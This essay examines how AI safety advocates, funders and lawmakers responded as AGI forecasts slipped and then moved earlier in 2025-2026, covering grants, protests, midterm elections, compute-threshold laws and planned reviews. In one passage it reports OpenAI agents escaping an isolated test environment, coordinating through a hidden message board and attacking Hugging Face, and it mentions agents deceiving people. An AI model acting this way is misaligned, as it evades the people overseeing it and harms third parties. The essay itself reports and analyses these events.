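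Even people who worried about AI expected talk of a slowdown to sway policymakers. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would pick up the story and that preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent. Sacks was still attacking calls for better safety measures in January 2026, equating them with willfully abandoning the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

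The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up. In his account, their claims that language models would soon change the world gave AI companies free publicity, which helped make the companies rich. The claims also helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation, so the government wanted it for war before it was reliable. Marcus also fears a cry-wolf effect when real AGI arrives. He still wants far more work on AI safety, even if AGI is 10 or 20 years away.

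Marcus thought that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", partly because language models struggled with reasoning and planning. The mathematics that AI did in 2026 makes that objection much weaker. His other claim, that such warnings are publicity for AI, doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong, since an accurate warning that a product will be enormously powerful is an even better advertisement for it. People inside the movement make a similar point about its early years, when worry about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and later Anthropic.

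It is hard to say how much the publicity mattered. Investors could also see AI companies' revenue growing faster than most forecasters had expected, and would have noticed that without any talk of extinction. Marcus does not estimate how much smaller the companies would be if the doomers had kept quiet.

### What the people who had warned said back

After these attacks, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for a piece that MIT Technology Review published in December 2025. According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, his introduction to the piece in Obsolete, they were still committed to the cause and thought AGI both possible and extremely dangerous. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year.

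Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI would deserve a great deal of attention even if it were only possible sometime in the next 30 years. She added that experts had once expected AGI in many decades and most now expected it within a few years to 20 years, so a slip of a year or two had reversed little of the change. Hinton thought the important change was that people who are hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, now took the danger seriously.

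The researcher Jeffrey Ladish welcomed the later dates, saying, "Thank God we have more time." But Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". The extra time was less useful if officials took it as a reason to do nothing.

These replies are what the advocacy coalition framework would predict if the date was a secondary belief. Toner's is the best example, because she named a delay much longer than the actual one and said her conclusion would still hold. But the interviews are poor evidence about the rest of the movement. Lovely spoke to some of its best-known figures, and in Leland Jensen's sect the leaders sounded confident long after most members had stopped coming. An article about the movement's leading figures was also unlikely to include anyone who had quietly given up on AI safety that autumn.

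### Money, members and laws during the slump

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, its head of grantmaking on AI and biosecurity reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Those commitments more than doubled in the year when the forecasts moved later.

Some of that money arrived after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Redwood Research received a grant of about $36.6 million that November, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. FAR.AI, another research group, reported that several funders had made commitments to it during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Annual totals can hide a dip of a few months, and funders may have decided on some of these grants before August. Still,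 a funder that had lost faith in the cause would hardly have doubled its spending.

Protest groups publish much less. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI seems to have public membership and income records that would show whether it shrank in late 2025. PauseAI's British branch did grow. Its largest protest had once drawn fewer than 50 people, but in early 2026, before the forecasts moved earlier again, it helped to organize one of about 300.

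In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and more than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. The institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause had collected a little over 30,000 signatures. The 2025 statement gave no forecast of its own and only mentioned the companies' aim of building superintelligence in the coming decade. Signing takes little effort and famous names attract other signatures, so the larger number doesn't prove that the movement had three times as many supporters.

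State legislators kept passing AI laws. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December. Both bills predated GPT-5, so they are evidence that its launch did not stop existing efforts, but weaker evidence that new ones were easy to start. Also in December, President Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. His administration had favored deregulation since January 2025, well before GPT-5's disappointing launch gave officials a new argument for it.

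Credibility is the resource we know least about. No pollster seems to have asked people the same question before and after August 2025 about how much they trusted those who had warned about AI. Advocates in Washington said officials had stopped listening to them, but some of those officials had not been listening earlier either.

The coalition also gained allies in these months. Goldman (2025) noted in December that Catholic, evangelical and Baptist leaders were increasingly urging caution on AI, partly because of its effect on families. A concern such as children talking to chatbots does not depend on whether forecasters expect AGI in 2028 or 2030.

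### An incident, a resignation and two essays

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on site. Advocates in the coalition had long warned that AI systems might slip out of their developers' control, and the incident gave them an actual case, rather than a forecast, for officials to examine.

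In September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

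A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, summarizes Amodei's two reasons, neither of which includes a date: AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and current systems were misaligned enough to have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. By then the Senate was considering an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to build AI so that people can slow it, pause it or turn it off.

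On November 30 Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Protesters had demanded such a concession for years, but the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He may have been responding to a public mood that the break-in had helped create, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the campaign contributed.

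Online attention rarely turned into large protests. Nine days after Coxon's post, about two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" protest outside a software conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On October 20, protesters in several cities called for a freeze on rapid AI development and new rules from Congress; KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers the San Francisco rally. About 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally on November 21 (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). By comparison, the Nuclear Freeze drew up to a million people in New York in 1982.

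Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug organized a march of hundreds more people through London on December 5. Extinction Rebellion's own deadline for net zero had passed a year earlier, and it had since found another demand that fit its members' concerns. The marchers' complaints included the environmental damage done by data centers.

### Why the warnings still sound like hype

Many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated marketing. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and a warning that its product might kill everyone could also suggest that the product was very powerful. The technology critic Paris Marx makes this charge about apocalyptic scenarios in general, calling them a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products look more impressive and everyday harms less important.

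The charge is more plausible for some speakers than for others. A company's executives could gain from this kind of fear. But Coxon had just given up his job, and the 2025 statement called for governments to ban the product that AI companies were trying to sell, which is hard to explain as advertising. Marx's theory also fits poorly with university professors who have no stake in the companies. Even so, listeners can't inspect anyone's motives, and most of the people who know the newest models best work for the firms that profit from them.

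In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), Alex Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere but argues that few people believe them because they sound much too calm. Hubinger mentioned human extinction as though it were a curious fact about his colleagues. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally, but did so in the middle of a long and carefully qualified post. Wennerberg says most people who believed that would be out of their minds with fear.

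The coalition therefore faces an awkward choice between protecting its credibility and showing conviction. A forecaster who carefully states a 20% chance loses little credibility if nothing happens. If an onlooker is at first 50% confident that Shlegeris's estimate is reliable, and otherwise thinks the true chance is 5%, a quiet year should lower that confidence only to about 46%. But his careful language also makes some readers doubt that he means it. Stop AI's slogan, "AI will kill us all", makes its members' belief clear, but they would lose far more credibility after a quiet year.

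Millar, who studies the ethics of technology, objects to the focus on extinction even when the speaker is sincere. He calls existential risk a "sleight of hand" that always directs money and regulation toward a disaster that has not happened yet, while companies go on causing smaller harms such as manipulation and misinformation. He thinks large disasters usually grow out of small faults, so fixing current problems is also the best protection against future ones. That point is sensible, and many safety researchers would agree. His claim that worry about extinction produced weak regulation is harder to accept, because AI companies had their own reasons to lobby against rules and the safety groups were asking for more rules.

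Wennerberg also says few people outside a small community take the warnings very seriously, but recent polls suggest otherwise. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and in an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. People can tell a pollster they are concerned without changing how they vote or spend their weekends, which may be why the protests stayed small.

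### Party and data centers in the midterms

The elections of November 3, 2026 looked like a victory for the coalition. Gage counts $27.9 million spent by super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns) that favor lighter rules for AI, and $44.4 million spent by the super PACs of the safety groups and the populists. The main industry network, Leading the Future, lost all three races that she considers competitive. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The next morning, White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the cryptocurrency and AI industries had together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

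But the Democrats won more than 40 House seats from the Republicans that day, and party explains most of these results. Public First's network backed candidates from both parties with the same aim of regulating AI. All four Democrats Gage names won, while four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the industry's network beat the Republican backed by the safety network.

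The populists' perfect record has the same problem. Their two groups opposed candidates in 11 contests, and all 11 lost. But both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 losses involve only ten people, nine of them Republicans.

Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that larger shares named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

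AI itself mattered most in disputes over data centers. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that anger about them helped shape several important races. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It had found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Most of the 2026 advertisements linked the companies to high living costs or political corruption, though a few warned of AI's dangers. In *A generative election* (2026), the labor-minded critic Brian Merchant celebrated the results as a defeat for data centers and tech oligarchs, which is a different victory from the one safety groups had sought.

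The alliance can be useful to both sides. A town that refuses a data center because of electricity bills also makes it slightly harder to train a large model. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, describes how the backlash brought together people who agree on almost nothing else. But these allies can leave for their own reasons. If a company paid for its own power plant, many of the town's voters would get what they wanted, but the risk of losing control of AI would be unchanged. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the new Democratic majority to divide over AI because its members won on such different platforms.

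The safety groups were also divided, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, over whether to persuade companies to stop advancing AI or to make sure that the most responsible company stays ahead. Groups that want companies to stop must see Anthropic's success as part of the problem, even though others in the movement can welcome it.

Hashim thought Congress would probably pass a strong law in early 2027, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign it. As of early December 2026, the coalition had a friendlier Congress but no such law.

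### Did the coalition save itself?

The order of events suggests that the coalition got through the slump mainly because it had a committed funder and demands that made sense on a longer timeline. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments in 2025, before the break-in and before most forecasters thought progress was speeding up. Public First also began in late 2025, when former members of Congress set out to counter the industry's new election money. Neither step depended on a forecast that advanced AI would arrive soon.

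Coefficient Giving's growth in 2026 owes much more to faster AI progress. It was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year, and its commitments in August alone slightly exceeded its total for 2025. The first reason it gives is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and it cites rapid gains in capability, AI agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue. It also wants its grantees to be ready for a wave of new donations. It adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI were far off, which fits the rise in its giving in 2025, when forecasts were moving later.

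The break-in and the other incidents gave the coalition public attention that it had not managed to attract on its own. They depended on progress in AI, because a system from 2023 could not have organized an attack on another company. If AI had stalled after GPT-5, the coalition would probably have kept most of its funding for a year or two but missed out on much else that helped it, including the incidents and the executives' calls for a slower pace. The fights over data centers might have continued anyway, at least until companies stopped building them.

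This period was a mild test of whether AI safety groups can survive slipped timelines, because no prominent AI forecast reached its date and failed, and the later dates lasted only months. Peak-oil groups, by contrast, had to explain rising oil production for years.

### Depending on AI wealth

AI safety groups could lose their main funder, Coefficient Giving, as nuclear groups lost MacArthur. It recently approved more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, $68 million for the research group Epoch AI over three, and $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that will study alignment. Few other donors could replace grants of that size. Coefficient Giving has begun to rely less on its own main backers. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes.

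Those backers are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook. The next large donors will probably be the founders and employees of AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation hold about $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion, though only part of it would go to AI safety. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative" of the value of AI companies. If their shares fell, the money for examining their systems would fall too.

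Relying on donors whose wealth is in AI shares is a particular problem for a coalition whose timeline might slip. If AI progress stalled, investors would probably sell those shares and the coalition's warnings would look wrong, so its groups could lose money and credibility at the same time. There is also an obvious conflict of interest when a company's shareholders pay for the people who inspect its models, even if nobody ever asks an inspector to soften a report.

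Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, responded to such worries in an interview with Semafor, saying, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He argued that philanthropy can build safeguards faster than government can, that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves, and that the American and British AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his argument. Redwood could send an expert within weeks because a donor was already paying for one. A crash might also be survivable because the sums are so large. If AI shares lost half their value, Ransohoff's estimate would still imply about $18 billion a year for all causes.

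Berger's reply is stronger for the present than for the future, because most of his money does not yet come from AI companies. It also leaves out that the coalition could hurt its own finances by succeeding. Technology shares fell sharply in the days after the midterms, and Irwin and colleagues reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. Many of the coalition's supporters had hoped for that slowdown, but the fall in share prices made some of its future donors poorer.

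## What a coalition can settle before the date arrives

The AI Futures Project's forecasters had all said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At the start of December 2026, AI safety groups were within thirteen months of knowing whether it had. They have little control over the outcome, but they can decide beforehand how to talk about the date, what should trigger the rules they want, when to reconsider, and how much to risk on the forecast being right.

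### Hedging or urgency

Some advocates argue that hedged language wins no political action, because a legislator with forty bills to read will put off the one whose supporters say the danger might be three years away or thirty. These advocates also think overconfidence damages their credibility mainly with technical experts, who matter less now than the public and the officials who write the rules. In one online debate, the commenter simeon c added that no social movement has ever given well-calibrated odds, and cited Henry Spira, an animal-rights campaigner who was thoughtful in private but very unnuanced in public.

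This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because movements that failed exaggerated too. Spira also campaigned mostly about what laboratories were already doing to animals. Unlike a prediction that AI will escape control in 2027, those claims could not be disproved by a deadline passing.

The argument against confident dates is that opponents can use a miss against the coalition. White House officials declared the "doomers" wrong in August 2025, which suggests that technical experts aren't the only people who notice a miss. But the same episode also weakens the case for hedging, because the *AI 2027* forecasters had given later medians than their title suggested, and it did them little good. One possible explanation, from *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), is that most people treat a 10% chance of catastrophe either as nothing to worry about or as a certainty. If so,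 a hedged warning may fail both to move people and to protect the group that gave it.

The road-salting experiment suggests that a group can make a firm recommendation and still be frank about the odds, since students followed advice more closely when it came with a probability. The group might say, "This could be two years away or twenty. No company can show that it would control such a system, so Congress should require testing now." That statement would still make sense in 2030. The biologists who asked for a pause in some genetic experiments in 1974 were just as frank and got the pause, though a legislature may be harder to persuade than fellow scientists.

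Hedging can also mislead. If a forecaster sees a 60% chance of automated AI research in 2027 but tells Congress only that the date is uncertain, they leave out the most important thing they believe. It would be more honest to state the 60% and base any policy demand on reasons that don't depend on it.

### Rules that wait for an event instead of a year

A demand for action by 2027 loses some of its force in 2028. An if-then commitment avoids this by naming a condition and a response, without saying when the condition will be met. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, then the company will not release it until the model has safeguards that outside testers cannot get around. A company can make such a commitment voluntarily, or a law can require it.

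The condition could be an amount of computing power, a capability or an incident. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it trains a model. It learns what the model can do by testing it afterward, and an incident comes later still. Computing power is the least closely related to danger of the three, so the earlier a regulator acts, the weaker its evidence will be.

Current laws rely mostly on computing power. The table compares California's SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU AI Act (the European Commission's *Article 51*).

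| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes "high impact capabilities" |
| Other trigger | Yearly revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties | Same | The Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities or impact |
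| Who can change the computing figure | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, with yearly advice from a new state office | The Commission, which must update it when necessary |
| First advice due | By January 1, 2027 | 2028 | No fixed date |

None of these triggers depends on when AGI arrives. A legislator who expects it in 2050 can vote for SB 53 as easily as one who expects it in 2028, which may help explain the bill's broad support. Its backers included AI safety groups, labor groups and Anthropic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

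California and New York let companies set their own capability thresholds. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which both laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The company may change its thresholds if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If it breaks its own rules, California can fine it up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Companies therefore largely write the conditions that trigger their commitments and can revise them, which weakens those commitments considerably.

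Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such behavior. Nobody reported an injury from the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a security test, so lawyers could argue over whether California's definition covers it.

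Incidents can still change policy without triggering a legal duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, cited that summer's cases of AI agents escaping their environments and deceiving people when she called for international rules. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have backed an international body to monitor AI safety. But a campaign that relies on incidents has to wait for one, and the first might be the disaster it wanted to prevent.

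### Thresholds go out of date too

The main objection to computing thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous level of ability takes 10^26 operations to reach today. Developers could reach it with a tenth of that computing power after about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. The EU's lower threshold would cover such a model for longer, but it also covers more harmless ones.

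If a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a dangerous model, governments probably couldn't use computing power to regulate AI at all. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a finished model more computing time to answer. The California and New York laws count a developer's own later fine-tuning toward the total, which partly closes off the first method. No existing threshold law imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses after training.

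A law can stay current longer if someone has the power to update it. SB 53 originally let the state attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns and asked for yearly recommendations instead. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, much as American health officials could loosen their precautions for genetic engineering as evidence came in. But adjustable rules can also change for political reasons, such as when ministers raise a threshold because an industry asks rather than on scientific advice.

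Another approach is to regulate less by thresholds and more by disclosure. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Disclosure rules stay relevant longer because a duty to publish test results applies to whatever tests exist at the time. But they don't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model after describing the danger accurately.

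Replacing forecast dates with thresholds doesn't remove every date, because laws need starting dates, which also slip. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, but it has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

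### Agreeing in advance to reconsider

In mid-2025, Valentine asked people worried about AI to agree that if early 2028 felt much like 2025, they would pause and seriously question their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a certain level. Investors give the order in advance because they may find reasons to hold on once they are losing money.

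Valentine did not deny that AI could be dangerous, but he suspected that some of the fear came from emotional distress that people were projecting onto the world, which would make disaster always seem to be getting closer. He also thought that frightening people into action was a poor long-term strategy. Panic may help people trapped in a burning house, but it will only exhaust them if the danger unfolds over decades.

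Several people who replied thought 2028 was the wrong year. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2027 would be little evidence about roughly 80% of the forecasts on record. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because he expected growth in computing power to slow by around 2030 if AI had not transformed the world by then. This objection is weaker now than in 2025, because a quiet 2027 would count directly against the AI Futures Project's November forecast, although people with longer timelines could still say that it was never their prediction.

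Another reply was that Valentine had the order backward. If the danger is several years away, people should rest now and work hardest as it approaches, instead of sprinting until 2028 and then relaxing. Valentine agreed, but he hadn't thought it realistic to persuade people to rest immediately.

The deepest disagreement was over what to conclude from a year without much AI progress. If AI in 2028 is much like AI in 2025, forecasters should expect AGI later, but they have learned little about whether it will be safe. One commenter said that building a superintelligence to find out would be like pulling a trigger to see whether a gun is loaded. That is right about the danger, but it doesn't answer Valentine's concern about the people, since a community that misjudged the timing out of fear might have misjudged the danger for the same reason.

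Valentine also foresaw that if *AI 2027* proved wrong, its supporters could say that publishing it had helped prevent what it described. He asked people to work out beforehand how they would distinguish successful prevention from a mistaken forecast. Doing so would require the same kind of evidence as in the case of the year-2000 bug.

The proposal's biggest practical weakness is its vague condition. AI has changed so much since mid-2025 that early 2028 is unlikely to feel the same, even if people still do most AI research. Critics of the AI safety movement could then say that the predicted takeover had failed to arrive, while its members looked at the same facts and said that things were plainly getting worse. Some replies offered better tests, such as whether AI companies' revenue kept growing through 2026 and whether anyone committed to building training systems that use five gigawatts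 of power. Revenue has kept growing, which is evidence against a slowdown.

A group could adapt the idea by naming an event, a judge, a date and a consequence. For instance, it might say that if METR finds in January 2028 that human researchers still do most of the work at the leading companies, the group will withdraw its 2027 forecast, publish new odds and stop mentioning the old date in fundraising letters. But opponents might quote the promise whether or not the group keeps it. The group's leaders would have the most to lose from an honest review, which is a good reason to let an outsider run it.

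### Bets that groups and people can't take back

A group that expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 has a reason to spend everything now, because leftover money would be useless if the important decisions had already been made. But if the date slips, the group will have no money when it needs it.

Suppose a group has $3 million and can't raise more. Spending $1 million in a year produces one unit of useful work, $2 million produces 1.6 units and $3 million produces 2, because hiring in a hurry is inefficient. Suppose also that work done after the takeover counts for nothing.

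| Plan | Useful work if the takeover comes at the end of 2027 | Useful work if it comes after 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year for three years | 1 | 3 |
| $2 million in 2027, $1 million in 2028 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| $3 million in 2027 | 2 | 2 |

If these are the only two possibilities, the slow plan is best when the chance of the early date is below 40%, and spending everything is best when that chance is above 60%. In between, the group should spend faster than usual but keep something for 2028. The November forecasters' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so the middle plan is best for most of that range. The figures for useful work are invented. A group that expected easy fundraising could spend faster.

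People make similar bets with their careers and savings. Valentine had heard people say there was no point in saving for retirement. Some advocates complain that colleagues drop projects that would reach their full effect in about 2029 and choose quicker, worse ones, or rule out a doctorate because they couldn't finish it in time. But a doctoral student can be useful before graduating, for example by organizing other students. And someone who works on the assumption that AGI will arrive in 2027 can still pay into a pension, because the contributions are a small loss compared with reaching 65 without one.

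Keeping options open also carries a risk. If every group saves for 2030 and every researcher builds a career for the 2030s, too few people will be working on a danger that arrives in 2027. A coalition can divide this risk in a way that one person cannot, by paying some groups to work at full speed now while others keep reserves. Staff can't pace themselves for both a short timeline and a long one, so it seems fairer for donors to carry most of the risk, for instance through multi-year grants.

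### The same choices in three futures

Suppose that a coalition adopts all of this advice in January 2027. It makes firm demands but gives odds instead of a date, supports rules with thresholds that officials can update, promises a public review in January 2028, and keeps a year's spending in reserve. A rival coalition announces that disaster will come in 2027, demands an immediate halt to AI development, plans no review, and spends everything it has.

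Nobody has data on how either would do, so the rest of this comparison is inference, drawing on the earlier cases where they seem relevant.

If AI research is automated in 2027, both coalitions would gain credibility, and the rival would probably gain more because it named the year. Its prediction of disaster might still look wrong for a while if people saw many scientific advances and no catastrophe. AI shares would probably rise, so donors would have plenty of money, but new staff take months to hire and train. Membership would grow quickly, and some newcomers would want drastic tactics because they thought time had run out. A coalition with no agreed position on breaking the law could split.

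The careful coalition might regret its caution, because Congress could vote on AI rules early in 2027 and a more frightening message might have won a stronger law. Its unspent reserve would have done little good. The rules it supports would help somewhat. California and New York require large developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and automated research would begin with that internal use. But the summaries are confidential, and neither law lets officials stop the research. New York's first advice on updating its law would arrive in 2028, after automated research had begun.

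If 2027 passes and AI improves steadily toward the early 2030s, the rival would suffer most, because it would have publicly missed a date with no money left and no explanation prepared. The careful coalition would lose some credibility too, especially if it had repeated the November forecast. By the odds calculation used for the satellite group, a listener who began with 50% confidence in the coalition and heard it give the forecast a 60% chance would end with about 30% confidence. Outsiders might also lump the two coalitions together, as they did with climate protest groups.

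Funding would probably not fall much, since AI companies would still be growing and their employees would still be rich. If the religious sects are a guide, newer members who had joined because of the date would leave first. The review would be most useful in this case, because it would give members a planned occasion to argue about what went wrong and give officials something to check.

Updating thresholds would also matter most in this future. After five years of progress at even the slowest estimated rate, developers could use about 4 × 10^23 operations to match a model that had taken 10^26. A law that still used the old figure would miss many models as capable as those that had worried its drafters. The rival's demand for a halt would not have this problem, but legislators could argue against it by citing another five years of useful AI without a catastrophe.

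*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum essay from December 2025, asks people to prepare for a collapse in AI investment and a stall in progress. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. The essay's author expected the collapse to show that hopes for AGI had been misplaced, but feared that people might explain the failure away, for example by saying that safety measures had held AI back, or just move the date again.

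The essay's case for a bubble rested partly on the claim that AI could do little of financial value, but AI companies' revenue has since grown enormously. The essay's advice about how to react is still good. Investment could collapse even if the technology works, as it did with the internet in 2000, so falling share prices alone would not refute the warnings. Several years without better models would be much stronger evidence that AGI is far off.

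If AI shares fell, the coalition would lose money as well as credibility, since so much of its future funding depends on those shares. Whether a group survived could depend on having a year's reserve. The rival would probably close, and the careful coalition might shrink to a committed core. Opponents of data centers would have little left to oppose. The laws would remain in force, but fewer companies might owe the heavier duties, which apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York also charges these companies for its AI office, so the few that remained would have to pay its full cost.

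The promised review would be painful in this future because it would come when the coalition was weakest. Members would have to decide whether the work was still worth doing. In the comments below the essay, one person argued that even a 10% chance of AGI soon would justify the effort. Others replied that the money could go to nuclear disarmament instead, and that a needless pause might hold back medical research. One also pointed out that if a huge increase in computing power had failed to produce AGI, estimates of the chance of AGI in the following decades should fall too. The coalition could reasonably conclude that some of its members should work on something else.

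| Choice | Automated research in 2027 | Steady progress to the early 2030s | Collapse and stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm demands with stated odds | May win weaker laws in the months that matter | Limits the loss of credibility | Limits the loss of credibility |
| Thresholds that officials can update | Little time to update them | Keeps the law relevant | Officials could loosen them while nobody is watching |
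| Public review in January 2028 | Mostly too late to matter | Helps members and officials trust the next forecast | Raises hard questions when the coalition is weakest |
| A year's spending in reserve | Largely wasted | Helps a little | May decide which groups survive |

Groups in a coalition can make different choices. A group that lobbies Congress could spend nearly everything before a vote in early 2027, while a research group keeps enough to last through a crash. They would need to agree on this beforehand and explain it to their donors, because otherwise the lobbyists would look reckless if the date slipped and the researchers would look complacent if it didn't.
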